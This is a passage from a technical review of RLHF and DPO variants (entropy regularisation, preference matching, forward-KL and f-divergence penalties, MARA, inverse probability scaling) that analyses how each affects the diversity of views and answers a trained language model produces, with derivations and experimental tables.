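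They also asked the models for 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had GPT-4o-mini rate each response's agreement with the statement on a four-point scale. For the median statement, soft preference learning at a global temperature of 2 and DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.4 produced about the same spread of positions, and both produced more than ordinary DPO. The DPO responses at 1.4 contained long runs of nonsense. The researchers didn't compare the positions with a survey, so the experiment doesn't test proportional match.

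The mathematics experiments used a different Mistral-7B model, fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. A problem counted as solved if any of the attempts was correct. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a problem was "hard" if Mistral-Instruct-7B needed more than 64 attempts to solve it and "easy" if it needed four or fewer.

| Method | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 128 attempts | Easy, 1 attempt | Easy, 128 attempts |
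|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 34.2% | 98.8% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 26.4% | 98.5% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.6% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 92.9% |
| Soft preference learning, α/β = 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 24.3% | 98.4% |
| Soft preference learning, α/β = 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 21.9% | 98.2% |

On hard problems with 128 attempts, soft preference learning at 1.1 solved about 10 percentage points more than DPO and 4 more than the best temperature-scaled DPO. On easy problems with one attempt, it did 10 points worse than DPO. DPO was also best on medium-difficulty problems at every number of attempts.

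The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With 128 attempts, increasing p from 0.1% to 0.5% on a hard problem raises the chance of solving it from 12% to 47%. Cutting p from 34% to 24% on an easy problem barely changes the chance of solving it. A more varied policy can therefore solve more problems in total even when its average attempt is worse, as happened on the hard set.

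The gains are modest evidence, however. Slocum and colleagues drew 200 problems from each dataset, so a 4-point lead is at most nine problems. On the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult dataset, soft preference learning solved 31.9% at its best setting, compared with 28.0% for DPO and 30.6% for temperature-scaled DPO. With min-p sampling added, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did best on hard MATH problems.

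The third set of experiments tested calibration, meaning whether a model that gives an answer 70% probability is right about 70% of the time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model less calibrated than it was before preference training. As global temperature rose, calibration improved and soon passed that of the starting model, while accuracy stayed similar. The method therefore reduces overconfidence about facts, but a model can be well calibrated about facts and still misrepresent how opinions are divided.

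### The best settings are far from proportional match

Slocum and colleagues report that the method works best somewhere between α = β and α = 1. Their mathematics results use a global temperature of 1.1, very near the DPO end of this range. That makes α = 0.11, which still raises the survey shares to the ninth power. With a uniform reference, B would appear about once in 10,000 responses, compared with once in 25,000 under DPO. At a global temperature of 2, which the political experiment used, A would still make up about 99% of the output.

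Slocum and colleagues suggest that quality falls at large α partly because the preference labels are noisy, and a policy that favours the majority filters out that noise.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the same split and used it mainly to reduce entropy. They trained Mistral-7B with the weight on entropy at 0.8 to 1.2 times the weight on the reference term. As the formula predicts, entropy rose with this ratio, from 0.98 at 0.8 to 1.32 at 1 (ordinary DPO) and 1.72 at 1.2. Accuracy was higher with slightly less entropy. On the coding benchmark HumanEval it rose from 28.8% to 30.7% at a ratio of 0.95, and on GSM8K from 26.4% to 28.8% at 0.9, although the GSM8K figures have margins of about two points. The best ratio for a single attempt at a question with one right answer may therefore be below 1, whereas proportional match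 at β = 0.1 needs a ratio of 10.

### Deriving the regulariser from the match

Xiao and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They defined a preference matching policy as one whose probabilities equal the reward model's preferences,

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all responses),

and looked for a training objective with that policy as its optimum. They require the match only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

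Let R(π) be an unknown term, added to the reward of each response, that depends on the response's probability. With k possible responses, training maximises the sum of π_i × (r_i + R(π_i)) while the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so for every response

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant.

In a preference matching policy, r_i equals ln π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives

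R(π) + π R′(π) = −ln π + constant.

Differentiating once more gives the equation that Xiao and colleagues solve, πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0. Its solution is

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

C₁ adds the same amount to every response. The average of C₂/π is k × C₂ for any policy that gives every response some probability. Neither constant affects the optimum. The remaining term is −ln π, and its average is the entropy, so an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 produces the match. This is the same objective as soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0.

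Like their result for training without a penalty, this one assumes a flexible enough model and exact optimisation. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If they followed another formula, the regulariser would have to change, and Xiao and colleagues derive the replacement for a general class of such formulas.

### Why pure entropy produces nonsense

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with this objective, its output became unreadable. Its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens in its own responses, was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343.56 after preference matching. A model that picked every token at random from 2,343 equally likely ones would have a perplexity of 2,343. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose much less, from 5.48 to 7.15.

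Their explanation is that meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model is unreliable on the meaningless ones. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random gives ln 50,272, or 10.8 nats of entropy per token. Fluent text with a perplexity of 7 gives about 2. Over 100 tokens, the entropy bonus is therefore about 880 larger for random text. The reward model would have to score random text about 880 points lower to cancel that, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with a learned reward, the entire gain from training was about 4 points.

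This difficulty doesn't appear in the four-option example because all four possible responses are sensible, whereas a language model can produce any string of tokens.

### The conditional version

Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the pure entropy term to responses that the reference makes reasonably likely. For a chosen threshold, the conditional objective is the average of

r(y) − ln π(y), if π_ref(y) is at or above the threshold;

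r(y) − ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], if π_ref(y) is below it.

Responses with a probability above a threshold get an entropy bonus with no pull towards the reference model, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among the responses above the threshold, the optimal proportions match the reward model's preferences. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A complete 100-token response almost never has a probability that high, so these thresholds presumably applied to single tokens, which the proof doesn't directly cover.

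They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with PPO and compared these models' divergence from the reward model's preferences with that of models trained by standard RLHF. They again divided the reward by β.

| Model and setting | Divergence, standard RLHF | Divergence, conditional version | Length in tokens | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, threshold 0.3 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
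| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, threshold 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1, threshold 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 1.84 → 1.57 |

The text stayed readable, with a perplexity of 5.64 for Llama-2-7B in the setting shown. The match with preferences improved by 29% on Llama-2-7B. On OPT-1.3B, it improved by 24% at β = 1, where the comparison is with the fitted preferences, and by 41% at β = 0.1, where the comparison is with sharpened preferences.

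The remaining mismatch is large. The improved Llama-2-7B scores 1.57, the same score as a policy would get by always giving the response that only 21% of people prefer.

Responses also more than doubled in length, and many runs reached the maximum of about 256 tokens. The objective itself could cause this. Unlike a KL penalty, it omits the negative term ln π_ref for every token above the threshold, so each such token scores up to ln(1/0.3), or 1.2, higher than it would under a KL penalty, and these increases add up over longer responses. Entropy per token fell, while total entropy per response rose from about 113 to 200 nats on Llama-2-7B. So the policy got much of its extra entropy by writing more, and these figures are not evidence that it expressed more views.

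### Entropy without a reference in online training

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Training was online, so the policy wrote new responses throughout and the reward model scored them. Because a policy can raise its entropy by writing more, they divided the entropy bonus by the length of the response. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' summaries against summaries written by people.

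Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a KL penalty, but when an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, all three models overoptimised at that rate, whatever the bonus's weight. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably, but the 1B model did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8B model overoptimised at every weight, even at half that rate, and never beat the model it started from.

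The entropy bonus fell during stable runs and rose during runs that overoptimised. In Çağatan and Akgün's explanation, the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts towards text that is unlikely under the reference, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus doesn't limit this drift, because it rewards the policy for giving its responses lower probability.

Çağatan and Akgün ran two checks on this explanation. Tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update did not prevent overoptimisation in the 2.8B model, so large updates were not the only cause. Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that training penalised variety, prevented overoptimisation in the 1B model but not in the 2.8B model. The entropy term therefore seems to contribute to the failure but not to explain all of it. They ran each setting with only one random seed, and they describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

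Their entropy weights were also far too small for preference matching, which requires a weight of 1 on the entropy of the whole response. The largest coefficient was 0.5, divided by response length, which gives a weight of only 0.01 to 0.02 for summaries of 25 to 50 tokens. The KL runs used 0.05 without dividing by length, so their restraint was stronger as well as different in kind. Together with Xiao and colleagues' result, the experiment suggests that an entropy bonus alone can fail to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model if its weight is small, and can fill the output with random tokens if its weight is large.

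Work on tasks with checkable answers supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an entropy coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode at step 40, while 0.001 did not. According to *TRE* (2026), the danger grows with response length, because an entropy bonus moves probability to the thousands of invalid tokens at every step. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being invalid, a 32-token response has a 3% chance of containing at least one invalid token, and a 512-token response has a 40% chance. In its experiments, a coefficient of 0.0001 helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that strong results exist both with and without entropy bonuses, and concludes that their value depends heavily on context.

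### Can a weaker reference term hold?

Soft preference learning keeps a reference term, so the failures of pure entropy don't transfer to it directly, but they show what can go wrong if β is too small relative to α. Suppose the policy spreads out over e times as many texts, each e times less likely under the reference. Entropy and cross-entropy both rise by 1 nat. A KL penalty weights them equally, so the two changes cancel. With separate weights, the objective rises by α − β. At α = 0.11 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.01 per nat. At α = 1, with β still at 0.1, it is 0.9, and only a lower score from the reward model can offset it.

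Suppose the reference model gives 99% of its probability at each step to ten sensible tokens and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 30,000 unsuitable ones. If the reward doesn't distinguish between the two groups, the optimal policy gives the unsuitable tokens 8% of its probability at a global temperature of 1.2, 85% at 2 and 99.9% at 10. A reward model that penalises nonsense strongly would lower these figures, but its penalty would have to grow with the length of the response.

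Yet Slocum and colleagues found that soft preference learning never produced mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11. This is probably because they trained offline, on fixed pairs of responses. Those pairs contain mostly readable text, and the loss only adjusts the relative odds of the two responses in each pair, so training never directly rewards nonsense and probably stops far from the theoretical optimum. Çağatan and Akgün show that the loss of SimPO, a popular offline method with no reference policy, follows from an entropy-only objective with length normalisation and a fixed margin added. They similarly attribute SimPO's success partly to the limits that the dataset imposes. But SimPO still overoptimised on Pythia 1B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and worked well only at a lower one.

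The coherence of soft preference learning in offline training is therefore weak evidence that it would stay coherent in online training at α = 1. At ratios near 1, where it performed best on mathematics, the reference term is almost as strong as in DPO, so the risk of incoherence and the gain for minority views are both much smaller.

The conditional version of preference matching did run online, and its outputs stayed readable. It kept the reference term at full strength for unlikely tokens and removed it for likely ones, which suggests that the reference can filter out implausible text without setting the balance between plausible answers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) uses a related idea for tasks with few correct answers, computing the entropy bonus over a reduced set of tokens and adjusting its weight during training.

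The filter can also exclude minority views. Suppose the model answers the four-option question with a single letter, and the reference gives A 70% and the other letters 10% each. With a threshold of 0.1, all four letters qualify and the optimum matches the survey exactly. With a threshold of 0.3, only A qualifies. The reference term then applies only to B, C and D, and A's share rises to 92%, compared with 90% under a KL penalty at β = 1. A low threshold protects rare views better but admits more unsuitable tokens. In Llama-2-7B at β = 1, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised perplexity from 5.64 to 10.73 and made the match slightly worse.

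Other proposals change what the constraint applies to. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to the distribution over correct answers, which lets accuracy rise while preserving variety among correct answers. This requires a way to check answers, which doesn't exist for opinions. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality, with or without a KL constraint. If quality means expected reward, the version without KL has an optimum proportional to exp(r(y)/α), with α set by the required quality. Like pure preference matching, it therefore depends on the reward model giving nonsense a low score.

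## Other divergences, and rewards that stop rising above a threshold

Reverse KL stays small when a policy erases a minority view, so some researchers have proposed penalties based on other divergences, mainly forward KL. Others keep the reverse-KL penalty but flatten the reward, so the top answer scores no higher than other good ones. At small β, a forward-KL penalty leaves rare answers far more common than a reverse-KL penalty does, and a flattened reward can spread probability evenly over many answers. Neither method is designed to match how common each answer is in the population.

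### Why people expect reverse KL to choose one mode

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, based on how each behaves when a simple distribution is fitted to a more complicated one. Suppose the target has two equally large, narrow peaks and the fitted distribution must be a single bell curve. A curve that covers only one peak has a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A curve stretched over both has a far higher reverse KL, because it puts much of its probability in the gap between them, where the target has almost none. Minimising reverse KL therefore selects one peak. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, so it becomes very large when the curve misses a peak, and minimising it stretches the curve over both.

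GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this exercise with a distribution that had a separate adjustable probability for every outcome. Minimising either divergence then recovered both peaks. They argue that language models are similarly flexible. A model too limited to represent its target can still collapse, however, as Dymetman's policy did when it could use only the previous token.

The textbook rule also concerns the distance between a policy and its target, whereas an RLHF penalty measures the distance between the policy and the reference. Changing that penalty changes the target. The rule remains popular, though. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, attributes collapse to reverse KL and adds that minimising the forward KL to the target would require sampling from the target, which is intractable.

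### The family of f-divergences

Forward KL is the average of ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y) over responses drawn from the reference. Both directions of KL belong to a wider family, the f-divergences. Each is the average, over responses drawn from the reference, of

f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Writing u for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the table gives some common choices. The third column shows the divergence of a policy that drops an answer with a 10% share and keeps the rest in proportion.

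| Divergence | f(u) | Value after dropping a 10% answer | Can the penalised optimum drop an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u ln u | 0.105 | No |
| Jensen-Shannon | u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2) | 0.07 | No |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − √u)² | 0.21 | No |
| Forward KL | −ln u | Infinite | No |
| Total variation | ½ × the size of u − 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.11 | Yes |

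The last column depends on the slope of f near zero. In the first four rows, f is infinitely steep there, so giving a missing answer a tiny probability always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward. Total variation and chi-squared have finite slopes at zero, so a large enough reward gap can remove an answer completely.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, brought this family to preference training. They showed that, for divergences with the steep slope, the reward can be written as β × f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. The constant cancels when one compares two responses, which gives a loss for preference pairs:

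−ln σ( β f′[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β f′[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

With reverse KL, f′(u) is ln u + 1, and the loss is ordinary DPO. With forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u.

They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH preference data and drew 25 responses to each test prompt. In the results below, self-BLEU measures word overlap between the responses, so a lower score means more variety.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
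|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most variety and the lowest accuracy. If accuracy means ranking the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one, guessing would score 50%, so the forward-KL model had learned very little about people's preferences. The same β also restrains the policy by different amounts under different divergences. The extra variety may therefore come from weaker optimisation, which a developer could also get by raising β under reverse KL.

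### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for changing the divergence in *The Choice of Divergence*. They studied maths problems and database queries, where a program can check the answers. Before training, they drew eight answers to each prompt and set aside the prompts that the model already solved at least six times (seven for the stronger Qwen models). They then trained for reward with no divergence penalty on the remaining prompts, and applied only a penalty for diverging from the starting model on the prompts they had set aside.

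With forward KL, this second part amounts to ordinary training on the starting model's own correct answers, so Li and colleagues call it a rehearsal mechanism. It also saves computing time, because they can draw those answers in advance instead of running the starting model during training.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Bird, a database-query dataset. With 16 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Spider is a second database-query dataset. The maths column averages six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

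| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon on mastered prompts | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

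Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally on Bird, but forward KL did better on tasks outside the training data, where it prevented about 40% of the forgetting on Spider and all of it on maths. With more rehearsal, the model kept more variety but learned less. When Li and colleagues used every prompt for both parts of the Jensen-Shannon version, success with 16 attempts rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

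These results support rehearsing what a model already does well, but they don't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because the method also chooses which prompts and answers to rehearse. Contested questions have no correct answers to choose from. Applying the divergence to them without a reward would train the model to reproduce the reference model's mixture of opinions, which would in effect exempt those questions from preference optimisation.

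Other experiments favour reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for maths with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL for a second penalty, which limits how far the model moves from the policy that generated the training samples. Forward KL made training steadier but led to a lower final reward.

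### What a forward-KL penalty aims for

GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum of expected reward minus β times the forward KL:

π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Reverse KL multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, while forward KL divides it by the distance from the reward to Λ. The next table applies the formula to the four-option survey with a uniform reference.

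| β | A | B | C | D | D under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 17% | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1 in 25 million |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 0.25% | 0.19% | 0.15% | practically zero |

In the formula, Λ exceeds the highest reward by at most β, so every answer keeps at least β/(β + g) of its reference share, where g is the gap between its reward and the highest. At β = 0.1, D keeps at least 5.5% of its share, compared with less than a millionth under reverse KL. This is an advantage for minority views at the values of β that developers use. But the policy still gives A 94% of the time at β = 0.1, so most users would see only the majority's answer. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the forward-KL target may not be mass-covering. In their experiment with a model that should output 1 or 2 at random, a plain forward-KL penalty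 also failed to preserve both answers.

With a reverse-KL penalty, each gradient step reduces the policy's reverse KL from a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues' second objection is that a forward-KL penalty has no equivalent property. They prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, any target towards which the steps reduced the forward KL would have to change with the policy. Reducing the forward KL to a fixed target would mean fine-tuning on samples drawn from that target. They suggest that filtering a model's outputs for high reward and fine-tuning on what remains approximates this.

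The direction of the KL also affects how well the penalty protects against errors in the reward model. If a policy moves 10% of its output to text that the reference would almost never write, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, the forward KL is only 0.105 nats. The reverse KL would be about 10 nats if the new text had a reference probability of e^(−100). Because forward KL penalises dropping old answers heavily but adding nonsense only slightly, a developer who switches to it loses some of the protection that a KL penalty normally provides.

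### The reference's bias remains

Xiao and colleagues show that no f-divergence removes the bias inherited from the reference. Under each one, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds between two answers by a factor that depends on their rewards. With the reference that gives A 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the optimum at β = 1 is about 86%, 5%, 5% and 4% under forward KL, and 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% under reverse KL. Under either divergence, two answers with equal rewards keep exactly their reference odds.

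Xiao and colleagues add that reverse KL matches the survey exactly with a uniform reference and β = 1, and that no other f-divergence does so in general. Forward KL comes very close at β = 1 in the table above, but how close it comes depends on the survey.

They also state that preference collapse persists under any f-divergence when the reference never gives a particular answer. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis contains an exception, because forward KL doesn't penalise answers the reference never gives. Its optimum can include such an answer if it scores higher than every answer the reference does give. If the reference gave B, C and D equally often and never gave A, the optimum at β = 1 would give A 22% of the time. The exception can therefore restore a missing majority view but not a missing minority view, and ordinary training could not find A without first sampling it.

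The remaining argument for forward KL is that its penalty grows without limit as the model's probability of giving a reference answer approaches zero. But the penalty rises slowly. Cutting a view's share from 10% to 0.1%, with the other views scaled up in proportion, produces a forward KL of 0.37 nats, which is a penalty of 0.037 units of reward at β = 0.1. The penalty discourages a share of zero but doesn't specify what the share should be, so someone has to supply the proportions separately. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts responses into categories and uses either direction of KL to measure how far their distribution is from a mixture that the user chooses.

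### Flattening the reward

The simplest way to flatten a reward is to cap it. If every response above a threshold earns the same reward, the reverse-KL optimum keeps those responses in the same proportions as the reference model and suppresses the rest. Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, also cancels the differences in the probabilities that the reference model gives to the good responses.

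For each batch of sampled responses, the developer sets a threshold τ. Among the responses that score at least τ, the algorithm picks the one most likely under the reference, called the anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then receives the adjusted reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward, and training continues as usual. Substituting r̄ into the reverse-KL optimum gives every response above the threshold the same weight, π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β), which does not depend on the response's own reward or reference probability.

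Suppose two responses are above the threshold and β is 0.1. The first has a reward of 1.5 and a reference probability of 80%, and the second has a reward of 1.4 and a reference probability of 20%. The ordinary optimum produces the first response 92% of the time. Under MARA, the first response is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.5, while the second's reward rises to 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 4, or 1.64. The second's lead of 0.14 exactly offsets the reference's four-to-one preference for the first, so the optimum produces each response half the time. The split would be the same if the second response's original reward were much lower, as long as it remained above the threshold.

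GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on the task of outputting 1 or 2. Many runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often and were correct as often as ordinary runs. In the experiment on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, they used MARA to modify RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The scores in the third column come from a second reward model not used in training.

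| Method | Training reward | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly ahead of RLOO. Neither version restored the embedding distance of the starting model. The result is still encouraging because reward scores rose and the number of distinct answers did not fall.

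MARA was also applied to a language model that writes chemical structures, to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible within 10,000 evaluations. With MARA, the model found 6,834 on one task, compared with 6,569 for the ordinary method, and 5,635 compared with 5,433 on a second, more restrictive task. At a different setting of one hyperparameter, the ordinary method did better on the second task. MARA did not improve a broader measure, the number of structurally distinct groups of molecules.

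MARA has two weaknesses that matter for free text. It equalises the probabilities of texts rather than views, so a view with more acceptable wordings gets a larger share, as with an entropy bonus. It also removes the KL penalty's restraint on any text that scores above the threshold. At β = 0.1, a text 100 nats less likely than the anchor would gain 10 units of reward, about twice what training added in the experiment above. If the reward model wrongly scored such a text above the threshold, the KL penalty would no longer discourage it. The higher scores from the second reward model suggest that this didn't happen on the creative questions.

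### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* changes the reward in a different way. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which cancels the advantage that ordinary gradient training gives to common answers. If p is an answer's probability and r its reward, its score then changes at the rate

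r − p × (sum of all the rewards).

Suppose two answers each earn a reward of 1, and the policy gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The rates are 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 for the first and 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 for the second, so the policy moves towards an even split. In general, it stops changing when each answer's share is proportional to its reward. Adding a KL penalty pulls these shares towards the reference.

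The algorithm estimates p by counting how often each answer occurs in a group of samples, and it sets a minimum on the estimate so that rare answers don't cause huge updates. The paper tested the algorithm on problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured the share of solutions that the trained model could produce. For causal graphs, the share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with this algorithm. It rose from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for genetic programs. The algorithm's share on the causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the minimum.

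It also reports large gains on the same two kinds of molecule task that GX-Chen and colleagues used. On the more restrictive task, the standard method found 1 high-scoring molecule and the new method found 1,478. But the standard method found over 5,000 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, which allowed twice as many evaluations, so differences in set-up may explain much of the gap.

In the paper's small grid world, the policy could reach two equally rewarded destinations, one by 35 routes and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the policy ended up going only to the first. With inverse probability scaling, it kept going to both but settled on a few routes to each. A language model that did the same would still express every view, but would word each one in much the same way every time.

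*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to outcomes that can't be counted, such as images, by dividing each outcome's reward by the density of the group's samples around it. This scaling increased the variety of images and prompts in a text-to-image system.

Making each answer's share proportional to its reward does not make it proportional to the answer's popularity. The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between rewards, so a developer can add any constant to all of them. If D's reward is set to 0, the method gives the four answers shares of 61%, 25%, 14% and 0%. Adding 1 to every reward changes the shares to 40%, 25%, 21% and 15%.

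Using exp(r) as the reward would solve this problem. The shares would then be 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent whatever the reference, which is the result preference matching aims for. The paper's experiments don't test this use, because their rewards came from programs and simulations. Applying the method to free-text responses would require a way to sort them into views. A view can also gain probability directly only when it appears in the sampled group. With 16 samples per group, a view with 10% probability is missing from about 19% of groups, and a view with 1% probability is missing from about 85%.

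### Who decides which views are good enough

MARA is meant to spread probability across answers, and the threshold determines which answers are included. The table compares a plain cap with MARA at β = 0.1, using the reference that gives A 70% of the time and the others 10% each. In each row, the threshold is the score of the answer in the first column.

| Threshold | Plain cap: A, B, C, D | Divergence from population (nats) | MARA: A, B, C, D | Divergence from population (nats) |
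|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's score | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.06 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.22 |
| C's score | 78%, 11%, 11%, 0.2% | 0.16 | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% | 0.27 |
| B's score | 87%, 12%, 0.7%, 0.01% | 0.32 | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.41 |
| A's score | A over 99.99% | 0.60 | A over 99.99% | 0.60 |

Under MARA, a small rise in the threshold cuts D from a quarter of the output to almost none. The plain cap represents the population better in this example because the reference was already close to the survey. If the reference gave A 99% of the time, MARA's even split would be closer to the survey.

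When a reward model fits people's choices, its scores are logarithms of popularity, so a threshold on the score sets a minimum level of support. Setting it 1.5 below the top score admits answers that people choose at least 22% as often as the most popular one. In the survey, this puts the cutoff at 12%, which includes C and excludes D. The same threshold score may correspond to a different level of support on another prompt, because comparisons within a prompt do not set a common zero point for scores across prompts.

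A percentile threshold avoids that problem but is worse for minority views. Suppose the policy's answers match the survey and the reward depends only on the view expressed. The top 55% of scores for that prompt then all belong to answers expressing A, so only those answers pass a threshold set at the median, and MARA spreads probability over different ways of saying A.

Lowering the threshold to include D has a cost too, because it also admits any careless or false answer with the same score.

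## What restraint costs in reward

Every form of restraint gives up some of the learned reward, and for a KL penalty one can calculate exactly how much. In the four-option example, a policy that matches the survey gains less than half of the reward that full optimisation would add. The amount of reward lost can overstate the harm to users, because some of that reward is worth nothing to them, but it can also understate the harm.

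### The price of one more nat

As a developer lowers β, the optimal policy's expected reward and its KL divergence from the reference both rise. Write λ for 1/β, R for the expected reward, and Z for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging the log ratio between the optimal policy and the reference gives

KL = λR − ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to λ is R, so a small change in λ changes the KL by λ times the change in R. Therefore, along the path of optimal policies,

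change in reward = β × change in KL.

At β = 1, extra divergence raises reward by one unit per nat. At β = 0.1 it raises reward by 0.1 units per nat, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference for the better response. At β = 0.01 the gain is 0.01 units per nat, which corresponds to a 50.25% preference. In the range developers normally use, the last stretch of optimisation therefore produces improvements that people would hardly notice.

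*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* shows that these policies also have the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policies that earn the same reward. Minimising the divergence subject to a required level of reward gives the same formula, with 1/β as the multiplier on the reward constraint. If the reference is uniform, these policies also have the highest entropy possible for the reward they earn.

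The table applies this to the four-option survey, with a uniform reference and each answer's reward equal to the logarithm of its share. Always giving A yields 1.00 more reward than the reference, and the second column shows how much of that gain each policy achieves. The last column gives the chance that a random survey respondent receives the answer they chose.

| Policy | Share of the reward gain | KL from the reference (nats) | Agreement |
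|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 0 | 25% |
| β = 2 | 21% | 0.05 | 31% |
| β = 1 (proportional match) | 43% | 0.22 | 37.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 77% | 0.71 | 48% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.39 | 55% |
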